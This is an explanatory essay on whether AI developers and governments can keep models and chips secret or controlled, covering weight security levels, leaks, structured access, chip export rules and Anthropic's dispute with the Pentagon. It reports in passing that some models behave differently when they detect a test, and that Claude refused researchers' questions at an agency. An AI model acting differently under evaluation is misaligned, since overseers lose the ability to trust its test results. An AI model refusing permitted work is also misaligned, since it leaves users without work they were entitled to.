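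The formula also assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak, that one person's decision doesn't affect another's, and that a single leak gives away the whole secret. In practice people may leak only a small part of what they know. Friends may also leave for the same competitor together, and several of the Manhattan Project's spies had help from relatives. When leaks cluster like this, the same average leak rate produces fewer separate occasions for the secret to get out, so the secret is more likely to be kept.

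Not knowing the true leak rate also makes the secret look more likely to last. Suppose a founder thinks her team of 50 is equally likely to have a yearly leak rate of 0.1 per cent or 1.9 per cent per person. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that the secret survives five years is about 39 per cent, because she may have hired an exceptionally loyal team. She would be unwise to rely on this, since she may not find out which kind of team she has until the secret leaks.

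The formula leaves out hacking and independent discovery by rivals, both of which make the organisation's position worse. Still, it supports part of Yudkowsky's case for a tiny team. Aschenbrenner thought that thousands of people knew the leading laboratories' algorithmic secrets, and at almost any plausible rate of leaks, a secret known to so many would not last long. A laboratory can improve its chances by telling people only what they need to know, but researchers who can't see one another's work make slower progress and miss more mistakes.

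### Guarding the weights

Hardly anyone needs to handle the weights directly, so a company can guard them more closely than its ideas. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of security, each of which should usually stop attackers of a certain strength.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation |
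|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest insiders | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people for several years, with up to $1 billion |

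Size matters because an attack at the top level could cost more than 1,000 times what the Singularity Institute received in 2009. A defender doesn't have to spend as much as the attacker, but it needs specialists, secure buildings and equipment it can trust. RAND's experts recommended keeping the weights in a few closely monitored places, reducing the number of people with access and testing the defences regularly. They thought nobody could yet reach SL5, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

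One useful defence is to limit how quickly data can leave the computers that hold a model. If they can send out only one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model takes 23 days instead of a few hours, which gives the security team much longer to notice. The limit works best for a model with few users, because a popular service has to send out more than a megabyte a second in ordinary answers. It doesn't protect written secrets, because text takes up so little space. The spies' 10,000 pages would be about 30 megabytes as plain text and could be sent out in half a minute.

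The companies publicly claim security well below SL5. Anthropic's most specific claim is about its ASL-3 standard, introduced in May 2025, which is meant to protect the weights from criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not from the most sophisticated insiders or from states that specifically target the company. That is close to SL3, but with weaker protection against insiders. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it repeated RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

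Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels as targets. Its 2025 framework recommends SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. OpenAI lists the protections that its more dangerous models require but does not match them to RAND's levels.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and setting a target doesn't show that a company has met it. Outsiders also can't verify the thefts that insiders described to Jeremie and Edouard Harris. But those accounts are consistent with what the companies admit, since the companies don't claim that any of these standards would stop a state that tries hard enough. Even SL5 would not prevent distillation.

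### Leaks from AI companies

In February 2023 Meta began sharing a language model called LLaMA with researchers who applied for it. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum, and anyone could download them. This is the best-known leak of model weights, and it didn't require any hacking. Meta had given copies to many people it didn't employ and couldn't supervise, so there were far more chances for the weights to leak than if Meta had kept them inside the company.

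Early the same year, a hacker broke into an internal discussion forum at OpenAI and stole details of its technology. *The New York Times* reported this in 2024, adding that the hacker had not reached the systems where the company built its models. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but not the public. The theft suggests that companies find it easier to protect their weights than their employees' conversations, which may contain the algorithmic secrets that a capable rival wants most.

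Anthropic leaked information twice in one week in March 2026. *Fortune* found that nearly 3,000 unpublished files from the company's website were publicly accessible. They included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos that described the model as a large advance and warned about its hacking ability. A few days later, Anthropic accidentally published about half a million lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. People copied the code across the internet within hours, and the company couldn't remove all the copies.

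Anthropic blamed human error both times. Neither accident exposed any weights, so we can infer little from them about how well the company guards its models. But competitors learned from the first what a new model could do before Anthropic was ready to announce it, and from the second how a very successful product worked. A realistic leak rate also has to include honest mistakes like these, which careful hiring would not have prevented.

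The law can punish theft, though often only years later. In May 2022 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the chips and software that the company used to train large AI models. While still at Google, he became involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

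Ding's lawyers argued that the files weren't secret, because Google had let thousands of employees see them. The jury disagreed, but American law does protect a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to guard it. A small organisation that shares everything with its staff could find the same argument harder to defeat. The organisation would also depend on the FBI and federal prosecutors to bring a criminal case, and they could do little about a thief who had already left the country.

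## Whether access to models and chips can be restricted

A laboratory that guards its weights perfectly still has to decide who may use the model. Customers, outside researchers and the people who maintain important software all want access, and how much control the laboratory keeps depends on how it provides that access. Governments can also restrict chips, which nobody can copy over the internet.

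### From full secrecy to open weights

Irene Solaiman worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI before joining Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six options for releasing a model, from letting only its developer use it to letting anyone download and rebuild it.

A fully closed model may be unknown to the public, as DeepMind's Gopher was for a year. People use a hosted model by typing requests into a website or app. An application programming interface (API) lets them connect their own software to the model, so other companies can build products on it. Downloadable models come with their weights, and fully open ones also come with their code and training data. Solaiman's remaining option is staged release, in which the developer releases more of the model over time. How much control the developer keeps depends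 on whether each stage provides the weights or only a service.

Developers can also limit access to users they approve. They can later revoke access to a hosted model, but if users download the model, the limit works only until one of them passes on the file.

| Option | What outsiders get | Can the developer monitor use? | Can it refuse a request? | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
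| Fully closed | At most an announcement and some examples | There is no outside use | It refuses everyone | There is none to withdraw |
| Hosted | A website or app | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API | A connection for their own software | Yes, though another company's product may hide the end user | Yes | Yes |
| Gated download | The weights, after approval | No | Only when people apply | No |
| Public download | The weights | No | No | No |
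| Fully open | The weights, code and training data | No | No | No |

Keeping a model closed makes it harder for outsiders to find faults, as defenders of openness argue, and lets the developer choose which results outsiders see. A company might publish an image generator's pictures of animals but none of people, leaving outsiders unable to judge how it depicts different groups. Solaiman shared the fear that closed models would concentrate power in a few rich companies.

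Developers became more secretive after GPT-2. Up to 2022, they were generally willing to share language models with fewer than six billion weights, but large companies tended to keep their bigger models closed. Since then, however, Chinese companies have published models with a trillion weights or more.

### Lending the tool without the file

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why developers have much more control when they host a model or offer it through an API. People can then use the model without getting a file they could copy. Some biology laboratories similarly print DNA for customers and screen the orders, so a customer can get harmless DNA without owning a machine that could also make part of a weapon.

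Structured access depends on two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. When OpenAI first offered GPT-3, for instance, it let customers extract keywords from a text, banned spam, and decided case by case about programs that wrote social media posts. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version, since either would let them escape the use controls. The developer has to guard the weights, and it can slow distillation by limiting how many questions each customer asks.

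People with enough accounts can get around limits on how much each account can use a model. The accounts that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using averaged about 670 exchanges each, so a limit of 1,000 exchanges per account might hardly have slowed them.

Shevlane thought that withholding information was a poor substitute for controlling use, because anyone who knows enough to use a technology well usually knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem when they published DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text, without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. People who found replacement code online could use the chatbot however they liked, and everyone else couldn't use it at all.

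Developers can build some protection into a downloadable model, for example by making it require a secret key or stop working properly if anyone alters its weights. But users can attack these protections in private for as long as they like, so Shevlane preferred to keep the model on the developer's own computers. He recognised that this might cost too much for a university laboratory or other small developer, and suggested a central organisation that would host many developers' models and decide who could use them. A small developer would then give up some decisions to a larger body.

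### Restricting the weights of GPT-2 and LLaMA

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 in four sizes and published only the smallest, because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the others over nine months while it studied the dangers with outside researchers. Shevlane doesn't count this as structured access, because OpenAI lost control of each version when it published the weights. Withholding the larger versions was also a crude way to prevent misuse, since the smaller ones were worse at useful tasks too.

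The restriction on the largest version held for about six months. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had made his own copy, but others persuaded him not to publish it. In August, the two master's students at Brown University published theirs, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

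Researchers made some use of the delay. Researchers at Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the text from the largest version. But the detector would be unreliable where GPT-2's text was rare. If one article in 100 came from GPT-2 and the detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of human-written articles, people would have written about five in six of the flagged articles. It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because GPT-2 may never have been good enough to interest many propagandists.

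Meta's restriction on LLaMA lasted about a week before the weights leaked. The company had wanted to let researchers without huge computers study a strong language model, and its licence banned commercial use. In February 2023, the month Meta began sharing LLaMA, Solaiman warned that gated downloads were unreliable. She gave the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after Stability AI began offering access to a hosted version.

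Within two weeks of the LLaMA leak, a programmer had published software for running the model on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford had trained the smallest version to follow instructions for less than $600. Defenders could do very little in that time. But the leak may not have mattered much, because Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, that July.

### Restricting the use of Mythos and Astra

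Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic said when it announced this on 7 April 2026 that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic expected hacking abilities like the model's to spread soon, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely. It was therefore trying to give defenders the kind of adaptation buffer Toner had described.

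Some outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the first day. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, they belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord and used the login of a member who was an Anthropic contractor. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* adds that information from a breach at another company, Mercor, helped them guess the model's online location. They reportedly built simple websites with the model and attacked nobody. Anthropic said it had no evidence that their access went beyond the contractor's systems.

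This failure was less serious than the LLaMA leak because the intruders could use the model but didn't have a copy, so Anthropic could cancel the login once it found out. A more capable or less friendly group might have done a lot of damage before then, and would have had no reason to tell journalists.

The risk that outsiders gain access grows as the developer admits more organisations. Suppose each organisation has a 1 per cent chance per month of letting an outsider use its login. With 50 organisations, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one does so in a given month. Anthropic has since extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2 June 2026). With 200 organisations, the chance is 87 per cent.

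But a restriction wastes the time it gains if it admits too few defenders. The original 50 or so partners used their time well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla found 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. Repairs couldn't keep up, because people had to check each flaw, report it to the software's makers and write a fix. Anthropic benefits from publishing a large number, but its admission that repairs had fallen behind makes the account more believable.

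Nine weeks after the launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) describes as the company's most powerful model yet for wider use. The public model had safeguards against misuse, so people who wanted to attack software couldn't get everything Glasswing's partners could just by asking.

Competition had already made it less useful for Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced it, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which also made a large jump on cyber tasks. Anthropic couldn't make OpenAI hold its model back. Open-weight models were still about half a year behind on cyber tasks in October, so defenders had more time before those caught up.

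In June the American government also used Anthropic's ability to withdraw access, issuing an export order that shut down some versions of Mythos. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and the security company Dragos kept their access to the preview, but that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, so those cut off included defenders.

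OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. It released the model but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group to keep attackers from using them. A company can still earn money from the model's other uses, which makes the restriction easier to maintain. But ordinary customers use a model that has the dangerous ability, so anyone who gets past its safeguards may get what the small group has. It is too early to judge how long the restriction will hold or how much defenders will gain from it. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one will match Astra in about March or April 2027.

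The three older restrictions look very different depending on whether one counts the time until somebody got round them or the time until the developer gave up:

| Model | What the developer restricted | Time until somebody got round it | Time until the developer's wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Weights of the larger versions | About 6 months, by making a copy | 9 months |
| LLaMA | Weights, to approved researchers | About a week, by leaking the file | Under 5 months, for Llama 2 |
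| Claude Mythos Preview | Use, to approved organisations | Less than a day, by sharing a login | 9 weeks, for Fable 5 |

Anthropic's restriction failed fastest but helped defenders the most, because they had a specific task to do and one stolen login did not give every attacker permanent access to the model.

### The uranium monopoly

Governments have tried before to control a technology through its materials. From 1944 the Americans and British bought as much of the world's high-quality uranium ore as they could, including the output of a very rich mine in the Belgian Congo. They hoped other countries would struggle to make a bomb without this ore, even if they understood the physics.

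*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that the Soviet Union had mostly poor uranium ore, which made the simplest kind of atomic bomb much harder to build. That bomb works by firing one piece of uranium highly enriched in uranium-235 into another. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and separating enough of it from poor ore would have been slow and expensive.

The poor ore was still good enough for making plutonium, because a reactor makes it from the common kind of uranium. Plutonium doesn't work in the simple design, so a plutonium bomb has to use explosives to squeeze it from all sides. The amount needed for a chain reaction falls with the square of the density, so squeezing plutonium to twice its normal density cuts the amount to a quarter. Squeezing it evenly is hard, but Soviet spies had already supplied the American design.

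The Allies' failure to protect information had therefore weakened their control of materials. The monopoly also failed because Soviet troops had captured about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany, and the Soviet Union soon got more ore from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that controls on AI information and hardware may strengthen each other. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's chips, and the leader has a secret method that makes training ten times as efficient. The rival can then do only a hundredth as much useful training as the leader. If it steals the method, it can do a tenth as much, and if it also smuggles in enough chips, it catches up. Either control still helps if the other fails, but much less than both do together.

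### American chip controls

The most advanced chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because very few factories can make them. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and tightened the rules a year later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, said the purpose was to limit China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage.

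The Biden administration published the much broader AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide but exempted some buyers based on their location. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost completely barred. Most countries fell in between and could each buy roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027 by default, though approved data centre companies could exceed that limit. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that small orders, such as universities', would not need a licence, and that Nvidia called the rules "unprecedented and misguided".

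The rule also covered some model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model to many countries if training had taken more than 10^26 calculations. Open-weight models were exempt, in line with American export controls, which generally don't cover published information. The rule could therefore have stopped a company from losing weights it stored privately in a foreign data centre, but the company could still have published them for the whole world without a licence.

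None of this had much effect, because in May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the rule was not formally withdrawn until a new rule replaced it in November 2026. The new rule also removed the control on weights.

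Before the November rule, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. The rule is meant to stop this. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it starts on 19 November. Under its main test, anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if the data centre provides more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. Connected data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster between buildings.

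The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The leading laboratories' clusters have far more. DeepSeek said that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips about as fast as the H100, so 750 H100s could do the same training run in about five months. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to repeat the best Chinese work of 2024, and more if it used several unconnected data centres for separate tasks.

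Suppliers have to find out who a data centre's customers are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if the data centre won't say, the government will presume the supplier knew about any forbidden use. Operators that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence. An operator may need permission to start renting chips to a restricted company even if it installed them years ago, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The government can therefore claim some control over a chip after its sale, although it can't switch the chip off remotely the way Anthropic can cancel a login.

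The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had previously told companies that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it doubted its existing powers covered it. The House of Representatives has passed a bill on the subject, but it isn't yet law.

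### Smuggled and rented chips

Before November, the United States required a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, but smugglers could buy them in other countries and send them on. The new rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list because chips sold there might end up in China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report regularly.

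The main case behind the new rule concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese firms. American officials suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Singapore has investigated whether anyone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and possibly on to other places. Malaysia is investigating too. No court has decided whether Megaspeed broke the law.

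The investigation needed customs records, visits to data centres and police in another country, and still took more than two years to lead to a new rule. A state that is able to enforce a restriction may also put other goals first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to the company, and President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

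Estimates of chip smuggling are very uncertain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. China may get more computing power by renting data centres abroad than by smuggling chips. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites a forecast from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggling.

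If the United States could completely stop both the renting and the smuggling of chips, China would have about 60 per cent of the computing power in that forecast. Its developers would have to become about 1.7 times as efficient to do the same training. If efficiency triples each year, that would take between five and six months, or less if they also find more chips. Perfect enforcement might therefore roughly double the lag between American and Chinese models, which would be very useful to a leader with a plan for using the time. It would not keep the technology out of China, and the real effect will be smaller because the rule allows some renting and smugglers will evade some of the checks.

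Trump doesn't seem to want a permanent ban either. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he suggested Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. He would be trying to keep the US a few steps ahead in chips, like the military leader in Bostrom's example.

China can also restrict materials. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers need. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures against the November rule but extended its suspension of a ban on gallium exports to the United States until late January. American officials have to consider this threat whenever they tighten the chip rules.

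### What a developer can do alone

A developer that runs its own model can keep it closed, choose who uses it, monitor them and cut them off without anyone's permission. Even a small developer can do this if it has enough computers, though it may have to rent them from a larger company that can cut off its access. These restrictions apply only to the developer's own model, so they are useful only until a rival releases a similar one. That took 16 days in one case, but a similar open-weight model can take more than half a year to appear.

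Restricting chips takes a government, and usually several, because a developer can't make its competitors wait, inspect a warehouse in Malaysia or put a smuggler in prison. The United States depends on Singapore and Malaysia to trace missing servers, and some senators want to force the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Chip controls also protect a small American developer only from foreign rivals, and don't stop Google or Microsoft from outspending it.

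Shevlane suggested that governments decide who may use which capabilities and that developers enforce the decision, much as shops refuse to sell alcohol to children. He thought this could also address the worry that structured access gives developers too much power. Publishing the weights lets everyone use a model as they please, but it doesn't give anyone a say in how other people use it. It also doesn't necessarily help the weak, just as letting everybody buy modern handcuffs would still leave the police as the only people with the legal right to make arrests.

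Under this arrangement the developer would keep its model and its customers, but it would no longer decide on its own how people use the technology. A government that set the rules badly could make the developer cut off the wrong people.

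## Whether governments take control from developers

If a developer refuses to enforce a government's rules, or insists on stricter ones of its own, the government has four ways to get what it wants. It can compel the developer to supply the technology, punish the developer until it gives in, replace it with a willing competitor, or build the technology itself.

Compulsion, including its most complete form, nationalisation, works better for an existing model than for the next one, because officials can seize weights but researchers can resign. Punishment works if the developer depends on the state, or on companies that do. Replacing the developer is easy when competitors have similar models and impossible when nobody else has one. Building the technology itself usually takes a government longest, but then it has no private owner to negotiate with.

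### The atomic scientists

The American government built the atomic bomb itself, so the scientists who designed it had little say in its use. The army controlled the laboratories, the factories and the uranium. It could also threaten people who caused trouble. In 1942 General Groves drafted a letter asking for Leo Szilard to be interned as an enemy alien, but Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wouldn't sign it.

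In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack would make other countries distrust the United States and ruin the chance of international control. It also warned that neither secrecy nor a monopoly of uranium would prevent an arms race, because Soviet scientists could repeat the American work within a few years, as they did by 1949.

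Days later, a panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, told the government they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in political and military problems.

Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman, which 69 of his colleagues also signed. It asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Groves held the petition until 1 August, and Truman never saw it. It might not have changed his mind, since the scientists disagreed. In a poll of 150 at the Chicago laboratory, 15 per cent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. Another 46 per cent chose "a military demonstration in Japan", a phrase vague enough to include an attack on a city.

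Scientists had more success after the war. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers help run atomic energy and imposed harsh penalties for breaking secrecy. Scientists formed what became the Federation of American Scientists, lobbied Congress and supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. His bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave control to five civilian commissioners.

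The scientists had influenced which part of the government would control the bomb, but that control remained as strict as ever. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of nearly all the material for making bombs. It also made information about weapon design secret from the moment anybody thought of it, and allowed the death penalty for the worst leaks. When Oppenheimer's advisory committee opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb in 1949, Truman overruled it within three months.

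### Anthropic's two limits

Unlike the atomic scientists, who had knowledge and public respect but didn't own the bomb, Anthropic owned its model. It tried to limit what the American military did with the model. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later described the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She ruled for Anthropic, but neither side disputed most of the facts she relied on.

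American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received contracts of the same size that summer.

The military's contract with Anthropic already let it use Claude for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. The contract prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Only the contract enforced these limits. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, so it couldn't tell whether anyone was breaking the terms.

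In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers, for instance, and an AI could turn millions of such records into a file on everybody. Amodei offered to help the department switch to another supplier if it couldn't accept the limits.

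The department was also worried because in January an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the contractor was Palantir and that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, wrote that the question made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to the operation.

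### The ultimatum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits on lawful use. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to the military and the second treated it as essential.

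Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave the Defense Department and some others six months to stop, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic didn't cooperate in the meantime. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that nobody who did business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it.

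Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, which was worth $100 million a year. Over the first nine months of 2026, it would have brought in about $75 million, or 0.2 per cent of the company's revenue. Hegseth's order was far more dangerous. Amazon and Google provide Anthropic with computing and also sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so the order, taken literally, would have forced them to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law allowed this part of the order, but by then more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it.

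The department kept negotiating while it punished the company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws

Officials normally use the term "supply chain risk" for the danger that a hostile power has hidden something in equipment the government buys, such as a chip that copies messages. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that define the term differently. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, because a company contesting an exclusion under the second law petitions the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* compares the two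 laws' wording.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
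| Where Anthropic challenged it | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

### The ruling in San Francisco

Lin found that the government had broken both the constitution and the first law. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials were punishing the company for criticising them, which the First Amendment forbids. They had also given it no chance to respond before acting.

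She read the law as applying to covert sabotage, not to a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. The department had no evidence that Anthropic was likely to sabotage anything. Once Claude is running on a military system, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down, and the department and its contractors test every new version before using it. The government's lawyers accepted that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands.

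Lin also noted how differently officials had treated Mythos. In April the White House had discussed working with Anthropic on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it. She doubted that officials would do this with a company they really thought was a saboteur.

Her ruling let the department choose another supplier, but it blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which were the greater threats to Anthropic.

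### The ruling in Washington

The appeals court had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war.

In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled that the second law didn't require a bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to avoid certain tasks, and the majority thought this could count as manipulating Claude.

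Anthropic had argued that it could not switch Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department couldn't rely for ever on old models "trapped in amber". A later version might therefore refuse an order in the middle of a military operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

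The majority also found no retaliation, because the department acted when Anthropic rejected a contract term, not when it called for AI regulation. It excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic later had a chance to object and failed to persuade Hegseth. It also held that Hegseth could reasonably prefer a complete break to milder measures that would require examining every contractor's use of Claude.

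Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" after words such as "sabotage", she thought the word covered only similarly deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being declared a security threat.

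The judges seem to have disagreed about what one refusal showed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had discussed what was probably the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, not the one Anthropic made for national security work, and that the company had fixed the problem.

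The majority was right that Anthropic could change how a future version behaves, but so could every company that trains AI models. Testing reduces this danger but may not remove it, since some models behave differently when they detect a test. If the majority's reading stands, a secretary must still give reasonable grounds for excluding a supplier, but an open disagreement about how to use the product may be enough.

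### After the rulings

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case and reach the same result.

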